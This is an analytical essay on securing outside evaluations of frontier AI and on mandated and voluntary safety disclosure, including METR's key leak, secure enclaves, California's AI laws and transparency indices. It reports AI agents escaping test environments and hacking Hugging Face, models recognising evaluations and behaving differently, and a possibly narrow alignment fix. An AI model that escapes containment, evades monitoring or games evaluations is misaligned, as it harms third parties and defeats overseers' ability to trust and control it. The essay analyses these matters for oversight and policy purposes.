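Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to classify the security risks of outside evaluation. Google supported the work, which the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, published. It identifies seven risks:

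- Someone steals the model.
- Someone reconstructs its capabilities from the access provided.
- Someone tampers with it.
- Someone learns to bypass its safeguards.
- An evaluator exposes sensitive material by accident.
- An attacker steals an evaluator's login details or keys.
- Access continues after it should have ended.

METR experienced one of these risks in 2026 and narrowly avoided serious consequences from another. METR (2026) reports that in March one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app that AI had largely written. The app had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. The key had no spending limit, and METR was used to running very large experiments, so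 the heavy use didn't stand out.

The stolen key worked only on public models. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's websites and tried to trick its staff into giving up login details. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying its database. A bug in the tool made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some outputs from sensitive models that shouldn't have been in that database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen any non-public data.

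METR explained in February that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the people evaluating a model see its outputs. These measures probably limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose key leaked had no access to anything sensitive. But the May incident shows that sensitive data can end up in the wrong place even at an organisation with these protections.

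The incidents support the argument that evaluators need better security and that developers shouldn't send them copies of valuable weights. They are weaker evidence against white-box access itself, because neither involved it and both began with ordinary web software. A developer could avoid most of this risk by having evaluators work on its premises, but the evaluators would then have to trust the developer's computers.

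Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer who sees the questions could use them in training, deliberately or by accident, and future scores would then mean little. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues argue that existing arrangements neglect this need for secrecy. An evaluator who sends questions through the developer's interface normally has to trust the developer not to record them.

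### Secure enclaves and governed outputs

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can run a private model on private questions without either side seeing the other's material. Hardware attestation, a signed proof from the processor showing which software it is running, lets the evaluator check this remotely. An evaluation could work like this:

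1. The developer and evaluator agree on the software that will run the model, and the evaluator inspects its code.
2. The developer loads the software and the encrypted weights into an enclave.
3. The enclave calculates a fingerprint of the software and another of the weights. Each is a short code that would change if anyone altered even one bit of the original.
4. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer installed. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old proof.
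5. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the software's fingerprint with the agreed one.
6. The evaluator encrypts the test questions so that only the enclave can read them. The model answers inside the enclave, which releases only the agreed results.

A developer that attests only the evaluation server could still serve customers a different model. To rule this out, the developer would also run the public service in enclaves, and customers could check that its weights have the same fingerprint as the evaluated model's. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights.

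The slowdown from these protections seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without them. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced total output by about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The largest closed models run across many chips, so their slowdown could differ.

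Enclaves shift trust from the developer to the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the hardware could undermine the proof. They also need software that outsiders can inspect, which developers may resist because the code that runs their models efficiently is a trade secret.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with UK AISI and Anthropic. The pilot used a small public model as a stand-in, so it tested the procedure but did not show that the procedure would work for a full evaluation of a leading model.

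White-box evaluations are harder to run this way, because evaluators need to see some of what happens inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls for a "glass-box" arrangement in which evaluators would use a standard interface to study signals from inside the model without receiving its weights. Everything leaving the enclave would pass through a gate that limits the kind and amount of information released.

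Such governed outputs can make it practically impossible to steal the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. If the gate lets out 1,000 four-byte numbers per experiment, an evaluator would need 35 million experiments to extract that much data. The gate protects short secrets less well, because a sentence describing a new training method would easily fit within the limit. Someone still has to decide which results are safe to release, and if the developer decides alone, it could also block embarrassing findings.

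According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for use, but the evaluation interface has been designed and not yet built or tested. The proposal recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. When the evaluator sends a question, the developer returns the model's answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's computers. Unlike an enclave, this basic version doesn't hide the questions from the developer.

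The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce the proofs. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their zkLLM system could prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test questions would take 104 days on one machine. An evaluator could reduce this time by having the developer commit to all its answers, then asking for proofs of a random sample. If 5% of 10,000 answers came from a substitute model, checking 100 at random would have about a 99% chance of exposing the substitution.

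Even a valid proof shows only that a calculation was done correctly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) discusses a system in which several auditors combine their results and prove that they did so correctly, but the proofs don't show that the numbers each auditor entered were the model's real answers. Similarly, a developer could leave out its worst test results and still prove that it had averaged the rest correctly.

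### What the tools can't prove

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs work best against model substitution. If an evaluation and a public service both have valid proofs for the same weights, the developer hasn't swapped the model. But the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, filters or settings, so the proof has to cover those as well. A proof also can't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it.

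A proof also can't show that the developer chose the right model for testing. The developer might submit the model it is about to release while its staff use a more capable one internally. It might also have tried 26 other versions first. An enclave's attestation would accurately show that the evaluator tested the 27th, but not that the others existed.

Incomplete records are hard to detect. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a log since a certain date, but not that the log includes every event. Automatic logging would partly solve this. The developer's computers would commit to a fingerprint of every saved model and test result as soon as they created it. The developer could keep the contents private, but couldn't later remove an entry without leaving a visible gap. Such a log would still miss anything that ran on other computers. To check for that, an evaluator would need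 to compare the logged work with an independent measure of the company's total computing use.

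## Mandated disclosure in practice: what companies filed

Someone who has only the documents a law requires can't run any of these checks. Their information depends on what the company chose to write, and sometimes on whether the company decided that the law applied to it. New York City had a problem with companies making that decision under its law on hiring software, more than two years before California's frontier AI law took effect.

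### Local Law 144 and the missing audits

Local Law 144 covers employers who use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City. Since July 2023, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), these employers have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500.

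The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the software.

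For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because many may not use such software and others may use it in ways the law doesn't cover. Under the regulations reprinted in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a résumé can conclude that it is exempt and doesn't have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful.

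The 18 audits are consistent with almost any compliance rate. If 5% of the 391 employers used covered software, about 20 had to publish an audit and nearly all of them did. If half used it, only about 9% complied. The same problem arises in Dye's model of disclosure, where outsiders don't know whether a silent company has anything to report.

Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest this may be because an employer with a poor result can decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Or the law may have worked as intended, and employers fixed or dropped software that did badly. The published audits can't show which happened.

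Even honest audits of the same software may measure different things. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules let an audit leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if the summary mentions it. They also let the auditor decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, reviewed audits done under the law for their auditing company and list data reliability among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

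In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's consumer protection agency had found one. So vague rules on who is covered can't be the whole explanation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

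The Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Enforcement that relies on complaints is weak in these cases because candidates are supposed to learn from the notice that software screened them, and those who never get a notice have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists limited proactive enforcement among the audit's findings and says that the agency agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

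The penalties are also weak. If the city catches about one violation in 17, the expected fine for a single first violation is about $30. Fines can accumulate daily, but only after someone notices the violation.

The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses covered software. A missing statement would then be a violation in itself, and the city could punish a false "no".

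### What the frontier AI laws require

Laws on frontier AI mostly use a company's size to determine whether it is covered, which leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. SB 53 sets thresholds for the computing power used in training and for annual revenue. A company could still dispute whether it has crossed the computing threshold, since Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that few companies have publicly disclosed doing so. But there is little doubt that the largest developers are covered.

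| Law | In force | What the public gets | What goes only to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A safety framework and a report with each new model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, for a state agency |
| California AB 2013 | January 1, 2026 | A summary of the training data | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A safety framework, much as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
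| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request and partly for companies that build on the model |

A safety framework is a company's account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law's ban on false statements also covers what a company says about following its framework. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

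An analysis for the California State Assembly said SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law has developers disclose their intentions, when the risk calls for verified compliance.

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems of any size. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defense. The law requires developers to disclose 12 kinds of information about their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed it.

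New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it starts in 2027, so companies have not yet had to file anything under it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the act with the California and Illinois laws, all three built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will go further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

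The EU separates a public summary of training data from more sensitive technical documentation. The summary follows a European Commission template that includes, for example, a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped content (the top 10%, for large companies). The technical documentation covers topics such as the model's design, training process and energy use, and the developer has to keep it ready for the AI Office. Outsiders can't see it and usually won't know whether the Office has asked for it.

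Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before August 2025. Until then, a missing summary for one of these models does not establish noncompliance, just as a missing audit in New York City does not.

### The first training-data filings

AB 2013 forced companies to write about their training data, one of the subjects they had been most secretive about. A law firm's article on Mondaq says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published the required documents by January 1, 2026, "with varying degrees of detail". Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. OpenAI posted a short summary that touches on each of the 12 kinds of information, while Anthropic posted a more structured document. Goodwin expects other developers to model their filings on these two, so a thin early filing could lower the standard for later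 ones.

The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports that both companies said in their filings that their training data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic also said that personal information gets into its data as a byproduct of collecting public web pages. But "may include" is too vague for an author to find out whether a particular book is in the data, or for a researcher to find out how much of the data is copyrighted.

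It isn't clear how many companies filed. The training company AI CERTs names seven that published summaries by the deadline, including Meta, Midjourney and Character.AI, and says that most of the summaries were high-level. The encyclopedia article says that several major developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic still hadn't published anything in early 2026. Both accounts could be true. Each developer posts its summary on its own website and the law creates no central register, so a reader may miss a summary that has been published.

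xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court three days before it took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection has some force because, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out, AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, which is unusual.

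The lack of an exemption may also help explain why the filings are so general. A company that can't redact a sensitive passage can still word it too vaguely to reveal anything. Vague wording is probably worse for readers than a redaction, which at least shows that something is missing and which companies must justify under SB 53. California could allow redactions in AB 2013 filings on the same terms, in exchange for more detail elsewhere. It could also prescribe a format, as the EU does, which would make it easier to compare companies and spot evasive answers.

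### A dispute over "in conjunction with"

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation that a company had broken the law. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required.

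OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. At that level, OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. It also called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the matter in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

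OpenAI's conclusion was hard to check even if its reading was correct. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The available evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI acted in bad faith. Companies do write ambiguous rules by accident, and OpenAI disclosed its interpretation. But the timing is a problem, because the company resolved the ambiguity in its own favor in the same document that announced the release. SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the change and explain it within 30 days. OpenAI could have clarified the wording before it had a model whose release depended on how it was read.

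California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That is normal for a prosecutor, but it means the public can't tell whether the state examined the claim and rejected it, is still examining it, or never examined it.

### The attack that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 didn't apply to the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

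The reason is how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent can therefore break into another company's servers without triggering a report if it hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage.

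The legislature chose these limits, so they aren't evidence of evasion by OpenAI. In August, the company asked California to extend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information.

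When the law sets no deadline, companies decide for themselves when to disclose. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean toward disclosure "even when significance is uncertain".

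### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit concerns what the company said about safety, but it doesn't appear to rest on the new disclosure laws. Its two claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which in California includes deceiving consumers. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post summarizing the alleged violations, doesn't list SB 53 among them.

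The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own policies and ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

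OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Older consumer law probably suits the state's case better than SB 53. It covers statements about safety in general, while SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risk and excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith. Under consumer law, the state can also ask the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up profits from unlawful conduct. However, the penalties for each violation are much smaller. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety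 Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per defendant, while the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

### Forms of obfuscation

These cases include five ways a company can meet a disclosure duty, or appear to, and still leave outsiders little better informed. Sometimes the company is at fault. In other cases the law is badly written or the company has a legitimate reason to keep the information secret.

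| Form | Documented instance | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow definitions | Employers deciding that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their software | Vague drafting, which some employers may exploit |
| General wording | OpenAI's short summary under AB 2013 | A law that asks only for a summary, plus trade secrets |
| Missing denominators | OpenAI's partial account of its incidents to California | Disputed |
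| Redaction | Blacked-out copies of messages in the same investigation | Possibly security, but outsiders can't check |
| Late or scattered publication | Agent escapes disclosed weeks or months afterwards | Partly investigation time, partly the lack of a deadline |

The California Attorney General cites an admission by OpenAI that its agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. Readers need the total number of test runs to interpret that count, because 80 escapes would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 runs but 0.0008% in ten million. They also need to know what OpenAI counts as losing control, since the figure comes from the company's own reports and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

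The complaint says that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" and described only a selection. If that is true, it is the most serious of the five instances, because the company would have known the total and been under a legal demand for information. Local Law 144 handles selective reporting better than the frontier laws do. Its rules require an audit summary to state the number of applicants and how many were left out of the calculations because their race or sex was unknown.

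Redaction is harder to judge. The complaint describes "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" about security incidents. These could easily contain details of unfixed flaws or the names of other victims. But that is a stronger reason to withhold the details from the public than from the state's lawyers, who can usually agree to keep them confidential. SB 53's requirement to keep the full text of redacted documents helps only if an official eventually asks to see it.

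Delaying disclosure can also be legitimate, because announcing a security flaw before it is fixed helps attackers, and early accounts of an incident are often wrong. Neither reason explains why a company would say nothing until an outside researcher finds the incident. A law could distinguish legitimate delay from this kind of silence by requiring a brief private notice to officials within days and a fuller public account once the danger has passed.

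Spreading disclosures across several documents is usually less suspicious. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, covering threats such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic had supported the law, and there are good reasons to keep legal duties separate from promises that go beyond them. Still, readers now have to compare two overlapping documents to know which commitments California can enforce. The new framework was also published on a web portal that made it awkward to download or copy.

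Comparing companies under the same law is one of the better ways to detect bad faith. If Anthropic can describe its training data in a structured document without obvious harm, a competitor that writes a few lines can't easily blame the law or the need for secrecy. Comparing one company's filings over time may also help. Aghamolla and Smith's model predicts that companies write obscurely when the news is very bad, so a company that switches from exact numbers to general remarks in bad years deserves suspicion. Outsiders can't yet compare years under the Californian laws because there has been only one year of filings.

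### What mandates have achieved so far

Defenders of mandates can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that even an uninformative filing puts a company on record, so the state can punish it if the statement is false. Mandates also reach companies that would otherwise publish nothing.

The first argument has only limited support so far. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the Midas Project could make its accusation because it had both the framework and the system card. OpenAI had published such documents before any law required them, so SB 53's contribution was to make breaking the promises in them a possible offense. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law sets a low floor, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as long as it is honest and follows the current version. But before 2026, a company that ignored its plan mainly risked embarrassment.

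The suit against OpenAI supports the argument less directly. It shows that a state can use a company's safety statements against it, even if the law didn't require them. A law that punishes only false statements also gives companies a reason to say less. A disclosure mandate limits this problem by making companies publish something on each required subject, but they can still use vague language that is difficult to prove false. The record would be more useful if the law required facts that an investigator could later compare with internal documents, such as the number of tests run and the date staff discovered an incident.

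The case that mandates reach reluctant companies is stronger. Eighteen employers published bias audits of their hiring software under Local Law 144, and few would have done so without it. Leading developers issued written statements about their training data to comply with AB 2013. xAI challenged that law in court, which suggests that it expected the law to burden it. A company has little reason to fight a requirement that it can meet with uninformative statements, although xAI may also have been trying to prevent stricter laws later.

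However, AB 2013 depends heavily on companies being willing to comply. According to the Mondaq article, the law sets no specific penalty or means of enforcement, so the state would probably have to rely on general consumer law against a developer that filed nothing. Mandates get reluctant companies to disclose only if someone looks for missing filings and can act on them, as the Comptroller also found in New York.

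Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that disclosure laws can displace stronger regulation is also relevant to California. The state's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required audits and blocked some releases, and then signed the weaker SB 53. But two days after suing OpenAI, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

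## Discretionary disclosure in practice: what AI companies chose to publish

The leading developers published safety documents for years before California required any. One such document, the system card, grew out of the "model card", a short information sheet proposed in 2019 by researchers, most of them at Google. A model card stated what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI released a much longer system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and its competitors soon published similar documents. That July, seven American companies promised the White House they would report on the safety tests and limitations of significant new models.

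METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks, and Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. Risk reports are newer. A system card mostly lists test results, while in a risk report the company uses such results to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it later made risk reports a regular part of its policy. METR has reviewed some of these reports.

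At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. They agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

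Each company decides when that exception applies, and nobody can fine it for getting this wrong. The Seoul commitments also set no deadline for publishing a new model's test results. When a company releases a model without a system card, critics can therefore accuse it of breaking the commitments, and the company can plausibly deny it.

### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to measure what AI companies publish. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it names its main sources of training data or publishes a policy on whistleblowers. The score is the number of indicators the company satisfies.

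| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the researchers | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The lowest score in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Scores rose in 2024 partly because of the index itself. Companies could include information in their reports that they had never published before, and Wan and colleagues found that they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators.

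The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by stating that its model was capable of "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also includes a caution about the change in criteria. The average score might well have fallen even if no company had changed its practices.

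Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies lost a combined 93 points, with Meta and Mistral accounting for 66. Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, so its score might have dropped partly because the researchers couldn't find everything. Meta submitted one, but its score still fell from 60 to 31.

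The index scores companies on disclosure, not safety. A company earns the point for publishing a risk test whether its model does well or badly on it. IBM's score of 95, by far the highest of the 13 companies, therefore doesn't mean its models are the safest. Every indicator counts equally, so disclosing the amount of water used in training earns as much as disclosing the results of risk tests before release. The researchers' scores also don't confirm that what companies disclose is true.

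The index is more useful for showing which subjects companies avoid. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Disclosure theory predicts this kind of selective silence, and Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue.

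The project also produced some accidental evidence of how scattered the disclosures are. For the six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers ran an AI agent alongside their own search. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the experts had missed, and for an average of eight, it missed information that they had found. If specialists overlook that much after weeks of work, an ordinary reader has little chance of finding out what a company has disclosed.

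### Grading safety from public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to grade safety practices themselves. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

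Anthropic's grades ranged from a B+ for sharing information to a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got a higher grade for existential safety. So in the panel's view, a company can be fairly open and still have inadequate plans.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A company that monitors its internal models carefully but publishes nothing about it may get the same grade as one that doesn't monitor them at all. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, and its overall grade fell from a D to an F. Readers can't tell from the grade how much of the fall reflects worse safety practices and how much missing information.

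The grades also depend heavily on the panel's judgment, because each expert decides how to weight the indicators within an area, and not every expert grades every area. A few indicators reward cooperation or agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organized. The survey has still produced new information. Five companies took part in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency.

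### Do the published tests support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that reviews AI companies' safety claims, examined reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025 and concluded that they mostly didn't support those claims. The models often did well on tests of dangerous biology or hacking, and the companies rarely explained why they still considered the models safe enough to release. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models' abilities because they didn't try hard enough to bring them out in testing.

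Suppose a model beats most virologists on a written test, and its developer concludes that the model can't help an amateur make a virus. That could be correct, because laboratory work takes practical skills that a written test doesn't measure. But readers can't evaluate the conclusion unless the developer names the missing skill and shows that the model can't supply it. It would also help if the developer stated in advance which score would change its conclusion.

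Long reports can still be hard to interpret. Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The AI blogger thezvi welcomed the length in a post titled *Gemini 4 Argon* but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. The post also accused Google of switching its comparison between two older Gemini models so that the new one always looked better. Google reported in the model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which isn't informative unless the reader knows the thresholds.

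OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026 as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". The forum post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the largest improvement came on a test that imitated the Hugging Face attack, where the rate of misbehavior fell from 55.4% in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to zero. In more realistic work settings, the rate fell only by a factor of two or three, and less serious kinds of misbehavior were almost as common as before. The post argues that OpenAI trained away the behavior that embarrassed it without fixing the cause. A narrow fix would explain this pattern, but misbehavior that is rarer to begin with may also be harder to reduce.

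Transformer reports that Apollo Research tested Astra before release and concluded that its tests were of limited use because Astra wrote so often about being evaluated. The claim that Astra was the most aligned model therefore rested heavily on tests that Astra could recognize as tests.

These critics could make their case because OpenAI and Google published detailed results. A company that publishes two pages gives critics much less to examine. This gives companies a reason to publish less, which is a problem when disclosure is voluntary.

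### Late reports, missing reports and reworded promises

Four releases in 2024 and 2025 became the standard examples of how voluntary reporting fails.

| Model and launch date | What went wrong | The company's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Some results in the system card came from earlier versions of the model | OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied and noted that exact figures could vary slightly |
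| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No model card until about three weeks after launch, and then a short one | Google described the first release as experimental |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No system card | OpenAI said it wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI Grok 4, July 2025 | No model card until about six weeks after launch | An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but the results weren't public at the time |

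The o1 case is the mildest. Developers keep adjusting a model until just before release, and rerunning every test on the final version would take time. But the last adjustments can change the model's behavior, so readers need to know which version produced each result. The o1 case differs from Meta's use of a specially tuned model on Chatbot Arena.

Google and OpenAI both relied on definitions they controlled. Google made its "experimental" model available to free users within days, after which the label meant little to the people using it. OpenAI had a better argument, because GPT-4.1 was less capable than the company's best reasoning models and so less likely to create a new catastrophic risk. But a weaker model can still be easier to trick into harmful answers, which a system card would normally cover too.

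The late reports don't show that the companies were hiding bad results, since they were competing to release models quickly and writing a system card takes staff time. But a late report can't influence the decision to release a model, and people have already used the model for weeks by the time they can read about its risks. SB 53 now requires a report at release, but it excludes releases made mainly to evaluate a model, so a company might still try to delay its report by calling a release "experimental".

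xAI also missed a deadline for its safety framework. In February 2025, it published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and it promised a revised version within three months. The finished framework came out in August.

Other companies published frameworks on time and later weakened them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

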